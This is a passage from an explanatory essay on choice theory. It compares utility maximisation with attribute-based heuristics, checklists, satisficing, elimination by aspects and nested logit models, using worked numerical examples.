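p/P + r/R > 0.

The absolute values of these two terms are half the relative differences in chance and prize. If gamble 1 has the better chance and the smaller prize, the first term is positive and the second negative, so the sum is positive exactly when the chances differ relatively more than the prizes. If gamble 1 has the worse chance and the bigger prize, the sum is positive exactly when the prizes differ relatively more. If gamble 1 is better on both, the chooser takes it whichever attribute they look at.

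The rule comes down to comparing ratios. Gamble 1's chance is 1.5 times gamble 2's, while gamble 2's prize is only 1.4 times gamble 1's, so gamble 1 wins. A relative difference is just one way to measure a ratio. For numbers a and b, with a the larger, it equals

2 tanh(½ ln(a/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is a curve that starts out almost straight and then flattens as it approaches 1. For a ratio of 1.5, the logarithm is 0.405 and the relative difference is 0.4. For a ratio of 1,000, the logarithm is 6.9 but the relative difference is still just under 2.

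This makes the rule a case of the additive difference model. Each attribute's score is the logarithm of its value. Both attributes have the same difference function, φ(δ) = 2 tanh(δ/2), so the rule meets Tversky's condition for transitive choices on two attributes.

### From products to sums

Piantadosi and Hayden then moved to a much larger class of utility functions, those of the form

U(x) = g(f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ)).

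Here fᵢ gives the contribution of attribute i, and g is any increasing function. The option with the higher sum therefore also has the higher utility, so a chooser can leave g out. This leaves Tversky's additive model, which the chooser can rearrange into a sum of differences as before.

The new part is g, which Piantadosi and Hayden call a mathematically minor change with important practical consequences, because it allows the model to include products. If each f is a logarithm and g is the exponential function, then g(ln p + ln r) = p × r. In the first pair of gambles, gamble 1 is 0.405 ahead in log chance and 0.336 behind in log prize, so it wins by 0.069.

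The same method works if the chooser values money nonlinearly or distorts probabilities, as in prospect theory, because each distortion affects only one attribute. It also works for ratios such as food gained per minute of waiting. It doesn't cover losses, because logarithms are defined only for positive numbers. Nor does it cover gambles that pay one prize with probability p and another prize otherwise. Raising p makes such a gamble better if the first prize is the larger one and worse if it is the smaller one, and no single function of p can represent both effects.

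Choices between money now and more money later do fit. The standard model of these choices is hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward R after a delay D has the utility

U = R/(1 + kD),

where k measures impatience. This is R multiplied by 1/(1 + kD), which Piantadosi and Hayden describe as a measure of "soonness". A chooser can therefore find the relative differences in money and in soonness and go by the larger. The table shows two choices for someone whose k is 0.02 per day.

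| Choice | Discounted values | Relative difference in soonness | Relative difference in money | Both procedures take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £60 today or £80 in 30 days | £60 and £50 | 0.46 | 0.29 | £60 |
| £60 in 60 days or £80 in 90 days | £27.27 and £28.57 | 0.24 | 0.29 | £80 |

Hyperbolic discounting is best known for predicting this kind of switch, but comparing attributes also explains it simply. Delaying both payments by 60 days leaves the amounts unchanged but makes the two delays proportionally closer. Under exponential discounting, U = Re^(−kD), so ln U = ln R − kD. The delays then affect the choice only through their difference, so delaying both payments equally never changes the choice.

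Real choices may not fit either version. *Money Earlier or Later?* tested several models on choices not used to fit them. Models that compare attributes predicted these choices better than exponential and hyperbolic discounting did, and the best ones used a weighted average of absolute and relative differences. More recently, Scholten, Walters and colleagues (2024) wrote in *The unified tradeoff model* that evidence for attribute-based models of such choices is steadily mounting.

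These models differ from discounting models, and some of them produce choices that no utility function can match. Suppose someone weighs the relative difference in money against 0.9 for each month of delay. The relative difference is 1 between £10 and £30, and also between £30 and £90. Both exceed 0.9, so this person prefers £30 in one month to £10 now, and £90 in two months to £30 in one month. But the relative difference between £10 and £90 is only 1.6, and two months count as 1.8, so they prefer £10 now to £90 in two months. This cycle is possible because the difference function is curved for money and straight for delay, which violates Tversky's condition for two attributes. Observing such a cycle would be evidence against a utility stage. Predicting choices better than two particular discounting formulas is weaker evidence, because some other utility function might have done better than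 both.

### Three attributes

Piantadosi and Hayden write that their prioritisation rule has an equivalent for any finite number of attributes, but their algebra for the general case instead gives a sum of differences across all the attributes. With three attributes, relative differences are no longer enough to determine the choice.

Suppose a chooser multiplies three attribute values together, and the options are x = (10, 1, 1) and y = (1, 3, 3). The products are 10 and 9, so x is better. The relative difference on the first attribute is 9/5.5, or 1.64, in favour of x. On each of the other two it is 2/2, or 1, in favour of y. Someone who adds the relative differences will choose y, by 2 to 1.64, because the tanh curve flattens out and undercounts x's large advantage on the first attribute.

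A chooser who goes by the single attribute with the largest relative difference happens to get the right answer here, but gets the wrong one if y improves to (1, 4, 4). The product for y is then 16, which makes y the better choice, but the first attribute still has the largest relative difference, so the chooser takes x.

Adding up relative differences can produce cycles, as Tversky's theorem requires for a curved function with three attributes. One example uses the options A = (1, 3, 9), B = (3, 9, 1) and C = (9, 1, 3), whose products are all 27. B leads A by a relative difference of 1 on each of two attributes and trails by 1.6 on the third, so B beats A. For the same reason, C beats B and A beats C.

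Differences between logarithms still work. In the original example, x is ahead by ln 10, or 2.30, and behind by twice ln 3, or 2.20, so the chooser correctly takes x. But while a chooser comparing two attributes only needs to tell which gap is larger, one comparing three needs to know how large each gap is, on a scale that lets them add gaps on different attributes. This is the additive difference model with straight difference functions again, and it loses most of the simplicity that made the rule for gambles appealing.

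### The trade-offs remain

Rewriting the choice this way removes each option's utility but keeps the rate at which the chooser trades one attribute for another. Someone who multiplies probability by prize and someone who compares relative differences are both indifferent between a 0.6 chance of $10 and a 0.4 chance of $15. For both of them, the extra 0.2 chance of winning exactly makes up for the $5 smaller prize, and a researcher can learn this from their choices without knowing which procedure they use. Similarly, if someone discounts hyperbolically and is indifferent between £50 today and £80 in 30 days, a researcher can infer that their discount parameter k is 0.02 per day without knowing whether they compute a utility for each option.

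The same goes for the functions fᵢ in the general form. If the attributes vary continuously, choices usually determine these functions up to a shared unit and a separate zero point for each attribute, and the zero points cancel when the chooser takes differences. A person who compares options this way has everything they need to work out a utility for each option, but does the arithmetic in a different order. The order matters a great deal if we want to know what their brain is doing, but hardly at all if we want to know how much pay they would give up for a shorter commute.

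Someone who lets a 40 per cent gap in chance outweigh a 33 per cent gap in prize is still judging how much each one matters, even though the units cancel in relative differences. Another person might judge differently. If the value of money grew with its square root for that person, they would replace $10 and $14 with 3.16 and 3.74, which cuts the relative difference between the prizes to 17 per cent. They would prefer Gamble 2 only if its prize rose above $22.50, rather than $15.

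If someone chooses by comparing options one attribute at a time, making those comparisons harder should make their choices worse. *Multiattribute Decision-making in Macaques Relies on Direct Attribute Comparisons* (Perkins, Gillis and Rich, 2024) tested this with two monkeys. Each option was a drink of sugar water, with one bar showing its sweetness and another showing the chance of getting it. A bar's colour determined whether a longer bar meant a higher or lower value. The monkeys chose less accurately when the two sweetness bars, or the two probability bars, followed opposite rules. Their accuracy didn't drop when the two bars of a single option followed opposite rules, although that should have made it harder to combine the bars into a total. They also tended to look between bars for the same attribute rather than between the two bars of one option.

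The eye-movement data are less complete than the choice data because the researchers had to leave out trials in which the monkey chose without first looking at any bar, which were about a quarter of one monkey's trials and two-fifths of the other's. Perkins and colleagues conclude only that the monkeys' decisions rely at least partly on comparing like attributes, so the monkeys could also have been working out totals.

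### Apple juice against orange juice

The rule can compare chances and prizes because they are already numbers. In a commentary on Piantadosi and Hayden's *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice*, Padoa-Schioppa (2015) objected that the rule fails for most everyday choices because their attributes are not numbers. Piantadosi and Hayden had claimed that the rule covered an experiment Padoa-Schioppa had run with John Assad, in which the options were different amounts of different juices. But the flavour of apple is neither larger nor smaller than the flavour of orange, so there is no difference in flavour to divide by an average. In Padoa-Schioppa's view, the flavours can be compared only by computing their subjective values, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

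Piantadosi and Hayden (2015) replied in *Response* that the chooser can use a lookup table that gives each flavour a number. They noted that many models of choice have an intermediate stage like this, including Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's model, which gives each juice a number that researchers infer from the animal's preferences. They accepted that neither their method nor Tversky's applies to a choice without such a stage.

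The algebra behind the lookup table is correct. Suppose apple has the number 2 and orange the number 1, and a monkey chooses between two drops of apple juice and three drops of orange. Multiplying each flavour's number by the number of drops gives 4 for apple and 3 for orange, so a monkey that multiplied would take the apple juice. The relative difference (the difference divided by the average) is 0.67 for flavour and 0.4 for amount, so a monkey that used the rule would choose by flavour and also take the apple juice.

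But the 2 means that the monkey finds one drop of apple juice as good as two drops of orange. That is a subjective value, and if the option is a single drop, it is the value of the whole option. Padoa-Schioppa is right that the monkey can't compare the flavours without valuing them, but Piantadosi and Hayden are also right that it could choose between two drops and three without working out a total for either. Whether this counts as choosing without utility depends on whether "utility" means the value of a whole option or any value the chooser puts on a good.

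The monkey could avoid storing a number for each flavour by remembering only how each pair of juices compares, for example that apple counts twice as much as orange. These ratios would have to be consistent, though. If apple counts twice as much as orange, and orange three times as much as grape, then apple has to count six times as much as grape, or the monkey's choices will form a cycle for some sets of amounts. Storing one number for each flavour guarantees this consistency.

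### Tickets that cost money

Padoa-Schioppa's other counterexample uses lottery tickets. Each ticket costs C and gives a chance P of winning a prize R, and the chooser wants the ticket with the highest P × R − C. Padoa-Schioppa pointed out that this utility can't be written as a sum of separate functions of the chance, the prize and the cost.

For example, one ticket might cost $3 and give a 0.5 chance of winning, while another costs $1 and gives a 0.4 chance. If both have a prize of $10, their expected values, net of the ticket price, are $2 and $3, so the cheaper ticket is better. If both have a prize of $100, these values are $47 and $39, so the more expensive ticket is better. A rule that adds up the separate differences in chance, prize and price would choose the same ticket both times, because the difference in prize is zero in both cases.

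Piantadosi and Hayden replied that this example wasn't in their original paper but that algebra can deal with it too. As before, let capital letters stand for averages and small letters for half the gap between ticket 1 and ticket 2. Their version of the rule is to take ticket 1 when

(p/P + r/R) / (c/C) > C/(PR).

This is correct only if ticket 1 costs more. If the tickets cost the same, c is zero and the left-hand side divides by zero. If ticket 1 is cheaper, c is negative, and dividing by a negative number should have reversed the inequality. Suppose ticket 1 gives a 0.5 chance of $20 for $4, and ticket 2 a 0.4 chance of $20 for $5. Ticket 1 has a better chance and a lower price. But the left-hand side is −1 and the right-hand side is 0.5, so someone who follows the inequality will buy ticket 2.

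The mistake is easy to fix by stopping one step earlier, at

p/P + r/R > c/(PR),

which is correct whether ticket 1 costs more, less or the same. Multiplying both sides by 2PR gives a version that is easier to interpret:

P × (gap in prizes) + R × (gap in chances) > gap in costs.

Suppose ticket 1 costs $2 and gives a 0.6 chance of $10, while ticket 2 costs $1 and gives a 0.4 chance of $14. Ticket 1's extra 0.2 chance of winning, at the average prize of $12, is worth $2.40. Its prize is $4 smaller, which takes off $2 at the average chance of 0.5. So ticket 1 is 40 cents better before costs but costs $1 more, and the chooser takes ticket 2. Calculating each ticket's expected prize minus its cost gives $4 for ticket 1 and $4.60 for ticket 2, which leads to the same choice.

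A person could plausibly think like this without ever working out what either ticket is worth. So the reply succeeds once the inequality is fixed, but the rule has changed a lot. It now converts chances, prizes and costs into dollars instead of picking one attribute. It also falls outside Tversky's additive difference model, because how much a gap in chances counts now depends on the prizes.

In their reply, Piantadosi and Hayden widen their claim to any choice where someone can rearrange the utility equation to avoid the utility stage. This wider claim is true almost by definition. It is harder to find a rearrangement that a person or animal might actually use, and doing so requires a separate argument for each case.

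### Values with no common scale

Both sides of this exchange assume that the chooser can weigh apple against orange. Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that many everyday choices lack a common scale for doing this. They say that people compare options on a particular "covering value", such as how good someone is at research. Two covering values are incommensurable if there is no higher scale, such as utility or happiness, on which to compare them.

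Walasek and Brown's main example is a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and an average teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. If only research matters, or only teaching, the choice is easy. If both matter, Walasek and Brown think there is no fact about whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. Trade-offs are possible within one covering value, such as teaching. A candidate's extraversion could make up for a lack of conscientiousness if both traits help with teaching, but the same traits would need a separate set of weights for research.

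According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things can be comparable without sharing a unit of measurement, because we may be able to judge correctly that one is better without being able to measure how much better. Padoa-Schioppa calls apple and orange juice incommensurable because their flavours share no scale, but thinks the brain compares them by giving each a subjective value. Walasek and Brown deny that any such universal scale exists. They quote Padoa-Schioppa's remark that choices between incommensurable goods are ubiquitous, and take it to show the difficulty of looking for utility in the brain.

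Piantadosi and Hayden's rule also has a problem if Walasek and Brown are right, although they cite it as a utility-free rule that can mimic utility. The rule ends with a choice on one attribute, like the simple rules they favour, but to decide which attribute to use, the chooser must first judge a gap in one attribute against a gap in another. The university can't do that if research and teaching have no common scale. It could divide the h-index gap and the ratings gap by their respective averages, giving 0.43 and 0.55, but nothing would justify treating 0.55 as the more important number. There would also be no trade-off rate for choices to reveal. Walasek and Brown leave gambles out of their argument because they consider them unrepresentative of everyday choices, so the original rule for chances and prizes may still work.

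They admit that it is hard to prove there is no common scale, and they mostly argue that familiar puzzles become less puzzling without one. For example, how much people will pay to avoid pain depends heavily on how much money they have just been given, which would be odd if they had a steady exchange rate between money and pain. It would be less odd if that rate were easily swayed, so this evidence doesn't rule out a common scale.

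The most direct evidence they cite comes from experiments by Deparis and colleagues on flats that differed in rent and distance from the city centre. When people had the option of saying they couldn't compare two flats, they chose it almost 20 per cent of the time, mostly when they would otherwise have said they were indifferent. This suggests that some apparent ties are failures to compare, although people still felt able to compare the flats about four times in five.

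The psychologist Jonathan Baron thinks people exaggerate the problem. He imagines a pregnant woman with a dangerous brain infection, whose treatment would raise the risk of miscarriage by 0.00001. She would accept it without hesitation, which he takes as a sign that she can weigh the danger of the infection against the risk of miscarriage. Walasek and Brown reply that she could choose just as confidently by a rule that makes no trade-offs, such as putting the more urgent danger first.

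One easy choice can't show whether she is weighing the risk of miscarriage against the danger of the infection, but a series of harder ones might. If we raised the risk of miscarriage, she would presumably refuse the treatment at some point. A fixed cut-off could explain one such refusal. But if the risk she would accept rose steadily with the danger of the infection, it would be much harder to believe that she wasn't weighing the two.

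## Choosing by elimination: checklists and elimination by aspects

Shoppers often describe choosing by elimination. A car buyer might rule out anything above a maximum price, then anything without a manual gearbox, then anything that isn't a sports car, and buy whatever is left. The buyer never gives a car a total score, and a car's speed can't make up for too high a price. Yet Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti (2008) proved in *A Million Answers to Twenty Questions* that choosing this way is nearly equivalent to maximising utility.

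### From a checklist to a utility function

A checklist here is a fixed list of aspects in order of priority. An aspect is a feature that an option either has or lacks. The chooser discards every option that lacks the first aspect, then every remaining option that lacks the second, and so on. If none of the remaining options has an aspect, the chooser skips that aspect.

Suppose a tenant's checklist for flats is a rent under £1,000, then a journey under 20 minutes, then a balcony. We can turn this into a utility function by adding 1/2 to a flat's utility if it has the first aspect, 1/4 if it has the second and 1/8 if it has the third, or 2^(−i) for the i-th aspect.

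| Flat | Rent under £1,000 | Journey under 20 minutes | Balcony | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | yes | 0.625 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.75 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.375 |

When all three flats are available, the tenant discards C because of its rent and A because of its journey, and takes B. If B is unavailable, the tenant takes A. Comparing the totals leads to the same choices.

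This works for any list because each aspect is worth more than all the later ones together. To compare two options, find the first aspect that only one of them has. If it is the i-th aspect, that option gains 2^(−i) from it. In a list of n aspects, the most that the other option can gain from the later ones is

2^(−(i+1)) + … + 2^(−n) = 2^(−i) − 2^(−n),

which is slightly less. So the option with the higher total is the one that has the first aspect on which they differ, and the checklist keeps that option too. Mandler and colleagues use 3^(−i) instead so that their proof also covers endless lists. With halves, an option that had only the first aspect would tie with one that had all the others, because 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1/2.

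Anyone who uses a checklist therefore has complete and transitive preferences, and a utility function fits their choices perfectly. The function is additive, with weights that fall so steeply that trade-offs never happen. We learn little from this about what the chooser values. One of Mandler and colleagues' examples is a rule for treating young children with pneumonia. The doctor first rules out a certain antibiotic if the child has had a fever for less than two days, then rules it out if the child is under three, and otherwise prescribes it. A utility function can reproduce these decisions, but it adds no information beyond the rule.

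The result requires each aspect to be a property of the option that doesn't depend on what else is on the menu. Mandler and colleagues mention a customer who looks first for cameras on the top shelf. This customer might buy different cameras from two shops that stock the same ones on different shelves, so no single utility function over cameras fits. *A Theory of Choice by Elimination* (Masatlioglu and Nakajima, 2007) describes a diner who rejects any wine below the median price on the list. Offered an expensive, a moderate and a cheap wine, the diner will accept either of the first two. If the restaurant has run out of the cheap one, the diner will accept only the expensive one. No ranking fits both choices, because the first implies that the expensive and moderate wines are tied and the second implies that the expensive one ranks higher. Tversky's employer also eliminates options, by comparing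 job applicants with each other using a threshold, and can end up making choices that form a cycle.

### From a ranking to a checklist

Conversely, any ranking of finitely many options can be turned into a checklist. Mandler and colleagues show that 20 questions are enough for a ranking with a million levels, whereas asking whether an option is the best, then whether it is the second best, and so on would take 999,999.

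To see how, number eight flats from 1 (the worst) to 8 (the best) and use these three aspects:

1. The flat is 5, 6, 7 or 8.
2. The flat is 3, 4, 7 or 8.
3. The flat is 2, 4, 6 or 8.

From a menu of flats 1, 3 and 4, the chooser skips the first aspect because no flat has it. The second removes flat 1, and the third removes flat 3. This leaves flat 4, the best of the three. Each extra aspect doubles the number of levels the list can handle, so 20 aspects can handle 2^20, or just over a million. A shorter list wouldn't work, because k aspects give only 2^k patterns of yes and no, and a checklist can't choose between two options with the same pattern.

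Nobody could check a flat for the third aspect, "has an even number in the ranking", without having already ranked the flats, so this way of choosing is less efficient than it looks. Mandler and colleagues acknowledge that some options don't "group together naturally" in people's minds, so the shortest checklist may not be the easiest to use. Their first result shows that someone who actually chooses by rent, journey and balcony will look like a utility maximiser. Their second shows only that some checklist would reproduce a utility maximiser's choices, and that checklist may be no more plausible than a lookup table as an account of how the person thinks.

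If we fix the aspects in advance, the second result fails. Three aspects, such as low rent, a short journey and a balcony, make eight kinds of flat, which a person could rank in 40,320 ways. Checklists can produce only 48 of these rankings, because there are six orders for the aspects and eight combinations of wanting or avoiding each one. Suppose someone adds up points, with 4 for low rent, 3 for a short journey and 2 for a balcony. They prefer a flat with only low rent to one with only a short journey or only a balcony, but they prefer a flat with both a short journey and a balcony to the one with only low rent, by 5 points to 4. No checklist of these three aspects gives all three preferences. So some choices fit an additive utility function but no checklist of the stated aspects, while any choices that fit such a checklist also fit an additive utility function.

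### A consistent ranking with no utility function

The economist Gerard Debreu showed in 1954 that a complete and transitive ranking can lack a utility function when attributes vary continuously. Suppose a tenant ranks flats lexicographically, always preferring the lower rent, however small the difference, and using the journey to work only to break exact ties. Suppose also that rents can be any real number and that two flats are available at each rent, one near work and one far away. At each rent, a utility function has to give the near flat a higher number than the far one, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different rents can't overlap, because both flats at a lower rent rank above both flats at a higher rent. Every gap contains at least one fraction, so each rent would need a fraction of its own. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so no such function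 exists.

A checklist can't reproduce this ranking either. Describing a continuous attribute takes infinitely many yes-or-no aspects, such as "rent under £900" and "rent under £899.50". The tenant would have to go through all of these before asking about the journey, and so would never get to it. A workable checklist has to mix questions about rent and the journey, perhaps asking for a rent under £1,000, then a journey under 20 minutes, then a rent under £900, so neither attribute has absolute priority. Mandler and colleagues conclude that checklist users resemble the textbook consumer, even though they seem not to make trade-offs.

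In practice, landlords charge whole pence, so even a tenant who always puts rent first has a utility function. Debreu's example limits what a theorist can assume about continuous attributes, but nobody could show from a finite record of choices that someone lacks a utility function for the reason in that example.

### Taking the first option that is good enough

Herbert Simon suggested that people often "satisfice", meaning they look at options one at a time and take the first that is good enough. Suppose a tenant always looks at four flats in the order A, B, C, D, and only B and D are good enough. If no flat on the menu is good enough, the tenant goes back to the first one. On every menu, these choices fit the ranking B, D, A, C, so utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1 reproduce them. But B ranks above D only because the tenant sees it first. A tenant who looked at both might much prefer D, and then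 the utilities would fit every choice but rank the two flats in the wrong order.

Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, detected this kind of search by recording provisional choices as well as final ones. Each option in their experiment was an amount of money, written as an arithmetic problem in words, so the best option was the largest amount. Participants could select an option at any time and change it as often as they liked. The experimenters paid them the amount they had selected at a random moment, so it made sense to keep the best option found so far selected. Participants mostly switched to larger amounts, as they would if they were working through the options one by one. Most stopped once they had found an amount above a certain level, even though an option they hadn't read might have been larger. That level depended on the number of options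 and the difficulty of the sums.

The provisional choices show that people often stopped before finding the best option, but they don't rule out a utility stage. In this experiment, people had to work out a total for each option they considered. By contrast, someone looking for a flat could satisfice without totals, by setting separate minimum standards for rent, journey and space.

The order of search may also change from day to day. The tenant's choices will then vary, but each order still produces a ranking. If the order doesn't depend on the menu, the recorded choices will fit a random utility model, in which the chooser draws a ranking at random each time.

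### Elimination by aspects

*Elimination by aspects* (Tversky, 1972) presents the best-known theory of choice by elimination, in which people choose each aspect at random instead of following a fixed list. Each aspect a has a positive weight w(a). The chooser picks an aspect with probability proportional to its weight, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left. At each step, the chooser ignores aspects that all or none of the remaining options have.

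To write this as a formula, let P(x, M) be the probability of choosing x from menu M. Let W be the total weight of the aspects that some but not all of the options on M have, and let M_a be the options on M that have aspect a. Then

P(x, M) = Σ [w(a)/W] × P(x, M_a),

where the sum covers those of x's aspects that count towards W. The formula is recursive because it uses the probabilities for smaller menus to find those for larger ones. Once x is the only option left, its probability is 1.

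In Tversky's example, two travel agencies each offer a tour of Europe and a tour of the Far East. A customer likes the two destinations equally and has no preference between the agencies, so the chances are even between any two of the four tours. Suppose the menu has agency 1's tour of Europe and both agencies' tours of the Far East. Luce's rule must give each tour a probability of 1/3, because the odds between any two are even. But the customer is choosing between two destinations, so Tversky expected the tour of Europe to have a probability of 1/2 and each tour of the Far East a probability of 1/4.

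Elimination by aspects gives nearly these figures if the destinations weigh much more than the agencies. Suppose "Europe" and "Far East" have weights of 9 each, and "agency 1" and "agency 2" have weights of 1 each, for a total of 20. The customer starts with "Europe" with probability 9/20, which settles the choice at once. With probability 1/20 the customer starts with "agency 1", which leaves one tour of each destination, and Europe then wins half the time. The three probabilities are:

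- Europe with agency 1: (9 + 0.5)/20 = 0.475
- Far East with agency 1: (4.5 + 0.5)/20 = 0.25
- Far East with agency 2: (4.5 + 1)/20 = 0.275

As the weights of the agencies shrink towards zero, these approach 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

Adding a similar option can change which option is chosen most often. Debreu made this point against Luce's rule in 1960 with two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony and one of a Debussy suite. Suppose "Beethoven" has a weight of 11 and "Debussy" a weight of 9, and the differences between the two Beethoven recordings hardly matter. With one recording of each composer, Beethoven is chosen 55 per cent of the time. When the second Beethoven recording is added, each Beethoven recording is chosen about 27.5 per cent of the time and Debussy stays at 45, so the first Beethoven recording falls behind Debussy. This can't happen in any model where each recording has a fixed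 value and the more valuable one is always more likely to be chosen.

Menus of two don't show this. On such a menu, only the aspects that one option has and the other lacks make a difference. If x's unshared aspects have a total weight of A and y's have a total weight of B, then

P(x, {x, y}) = A/(A + B) = 1/2 + (A − B)/(2(A + B)).

Shared aspects would cancel, so A − B equals the total weight of x's aspects minus the total weight of y's. We can therefore treat an option's total weight as its utility, even though the chooser never adds it up. The chance of choosing x then depends on the difference in utility divided by a measure of how different the options are. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) notes that many common models of choice between two options, including logit, probit and elimination by aspects, are special cases of a single model of this form.

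### Why random elimination is also random utility

On larger menus, an option's total weight no longer works as its utility in this way. But elimination by aspects is still a random utility model, because a person who eliminates at random could make all the random draws before eliminating anything.

Suppose the tour customer puts all four aspects in order before looking at the menu. The customer draws the first with probability proportional to its weight, then draws each later one the same way from those left. The customer uses this order as a checklist, skipping any aspect that is useless because all the remaining tours have it or none do. Skipping these doesn't affect the odds between the others. With weights of 9 and 1, "Europe" comes before "agency 1" nine times in ten, whatever the other aspects are. So at each stage, every useful aspect is as likely to come next as it would be if the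 customer drew aspects one at a time while choosing.

Each order of aspects is a checklist that ranks the options. For example, the order "Far East, agency 1, Europe, agency 2" ranks both tours of the Far East above both tours of Europe and puts agency 1 first within each destination. Drawing the order of aspects at random therefore means drawing a ranking at random, and the customer takes the highest-ranked option on the menu, as a random utility model requires. The 24 possible orders of the four aspects produce only eight of the 24 possible rankings of the four tours.

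Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, derived Tversky's model by giving each aspect a random utility. This utility is the sum of a fixed part, the logarithm of the aspect's weight, and an independent random term from an extreme value distribution. The chooser draws these terms once for each choice, ranks the aspects from highest to lowest utility and uses the ranking as a checklist. The resulting choice probabilities are exactly Tversky's. The multinomial logit model is the special case in which each option has a single aspect that no other option shares.

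In this derivation, the chooser maximises utility when deciding which aspect to use next, not which option to take. Elimination by aspects puts numbers on aspects, but no step uses a utility for an option. We can still compute a utility for each option on each occasion by adding up 2^(−i) as before.

But some random utility models can't be expressed as elimination by aspects. In one such model, the café customer ranks the options ham, cheese, houmous on 50 per cent of days; cheese, houmous, ham on 30 per cent; and houmous, ham, cheese on 20 per cent. The customer therefore takes ham over cheese 70 per cent of the time and cheese over houmous 80 per cent of the time, but ham over houmous only 50 per cent of the time. Under elimination by aspects, if x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x must beat z at least as often as the lower of those two rates. Here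 the lower rate is 70 per cent, so no set of aspects and weights can produce this customer's choices.

### How to test for random rankings

To test all random utility models at once, we need to know which choice probabilities could come from some mixture of rankings. For menus of two, the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues used is one requirement. If we have choice probabilities for every menu, a complete test is possible.

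The idea is to work out how often each option must occupy a given place in the rankings. Ham's probability is 0.5 on the full café menu, 0.7 against cheese alone and 0.5 against houmous alone. On days when ham beats cheese but doesn't beat both, it must rank between houmous and cheese, so this happens on 0.7 − 0.5 = 20 per cent of days. The probability that ham comes last is

1 − 0.7 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.3.

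The final 0.5 goes back in because days when ham beats both have been subtracted twice. Both results match the customer's rankings.

In general, for an option x and a menu M, we calculate

K(x, M) = Σ (−1)^k P(x, N),

where N runs over every menu that contains all of M, and k is the number of extra options on N. If the choices come from random rankings, K(x, M) is the probability that x ranks above everything else on M and below everything that isn't on M. It therefore can't be negative. H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak derived these conditions in 1960. In 1978 Jean-Claude Falmagne proved that they are also sufficient, so if none of the values is negative, some mixture of rankings fits all the data.

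With three options, the conditions amount to regularity, the rule that adding an option to a menu never makes another option more likely to be chosen. With four or more, further conditions apply, and the test becomes demanding because researchers need good estimates of the choice probabilities on every menu.

Passing the test doesn't always show which rankings people have. With three options, the values of K determine how common each ranking is. With four or more, different mixtures can produce identical choices. Suppose a café adds egg sandwiches, and consider two customers:

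| | Half of all days | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| First customer | ham, cheese, houmous, egg | cheese, ham, egg, houmous |
| Second customer | ham, cheese, egg, houmous | cheese, ham, houmous, egg |

Two customers each take ham half the time and cheese half the time when both are available. If only one of these is available, they always take it. If neither is, they split their choices evenly between houmous and egg. The customers have the same choice probabilities on every menu, but they never have the same ranking. The first prefers houmous to egg only on days when they prefer ham to cheese, while the second does so only on days when they prefer cheese to ham. Observing one choice a day can't reveal this difference, but asking the customers for their full rankings would.

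### Buses, cars and nested logit

Transport researchers often use nested logit, a random utility model that groups similar options into nests. Two buses might form one nest, with a car on its own. The random parts of the two buses' utilities are correlated, so a new bus takes more passengers from the other bus than from the car. Elimination by aspects has the same effect if the buses share an aspect. Batley and Daly (2006), in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice*, asked when the two models are exactly equivalent.

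Suppose the slow bus has an aspect of its own with weight 1, the fast bus has one with weight 3, both share the aspect "bus" with weight 2, and the car has an aspect with weight 6. Elimination by aspects then gives the car a probability of 6/12, or 50 per cent. The buses split the other half in the ratio 1 to 3, so the slow bus gets 12.5 per cent and the fast bus gets 37.5 per cent.

Nested logit finds the probability of choosing the bus nest and splits it between the buses:

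P(either bus) = (A + B)^μ / ((A + B)^μ + C),

P(slow bus, given that it is a bus) = A/(A + B).

A, B and C are positive numbers for the slow bus, the fast bus and the car, and μ is a number between 0 and 1 that is lower when the buses are more alike. If A is 1, B is 3 and C is 4^μ, the nested logit model gives the same probabilities as elimination by aspects for any μ. Batley and Daly concluded that the two models are equivalent whenever the groups of options form a tree, meaning that no two groups partly overlap. *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models* (Kohli and Jedidi, 2017) gave a general method for converting the parameters of one model into those of the other.

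These conversions match the probabilities on one menu. Batley and Daly's conversion changes the parameters when an option drops out, although they thought that their equivalence also covered the smaller menus. If the parameters stay fixed, the two models give different probabilities. Under elimination, the slow bus beats the car with probability 3/9, and nested logit matches this only if μ is 1/2. With that value, the fast bus beats the car 46.4 per cent of the time under nested logit, compared with 45.5 per cent under elimination. To match on every menu, a constant multiple of t^μ would have to equal t + 2 at t = 1, t = 3 and t = 4, but a curve of this shape can't meet a straight line more than twice. An exact match on every menu is possible only if the buses share no aspect or if their own aspects have equal weights, which leaves just two points to match.

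Tversky and Shmuel Sattath wrote in 1979 that the models were close but didn't coincide. Batley and Daly called this incorrect, but it is right if the menus vary. But the difference is very small. A researcher would need more than ten thousand choices between the fast bus and the car to reliably detect a gap of one percentage point, and might need more if the other parameters could be adjusted. The economist Daniel McFadden compared the models' forecasts in 1981 and found them practically indistinguishable.

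Tversky and Sattath also found that two ways of eliminating options in a tree give exactly the same choice probabilities. One traveller might decide between bus and car first and only then choose a particular bus, which gives the slow bus a probability of 1/2 × 1/4, or 12.5 per cent. Another might draw aspects in any order. This traveller sometimes goes straight to the slow bus because of an aspect only it has (1/12), and sometimes draws an aspect the buses share and then picks the slow one (2/12 × 1/4). These also add up to 12.5 per cent. Neither traveller scores whole options, and an observer can't tell from their choices which of the two methods they use.

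Trees can't represent partly overlapping groups like those in the tours example, where each tour shares a destination with one other tour and an agency with a different one. Batley and Daly found that models from the nested logit family can match elimination in such cases only if one option's utility depends on the features of other options, which a random utility model doesn't allow. Kohli and Jedidi showed that a cross-nested logit model, which lets an option belong partly to several nests, can be written as a tree by listing the option in each of its nests. The two results are compatible because Kohli and Jedidi convert cross-nested logit into a form of elimination, not elimination into cross-nested logit.

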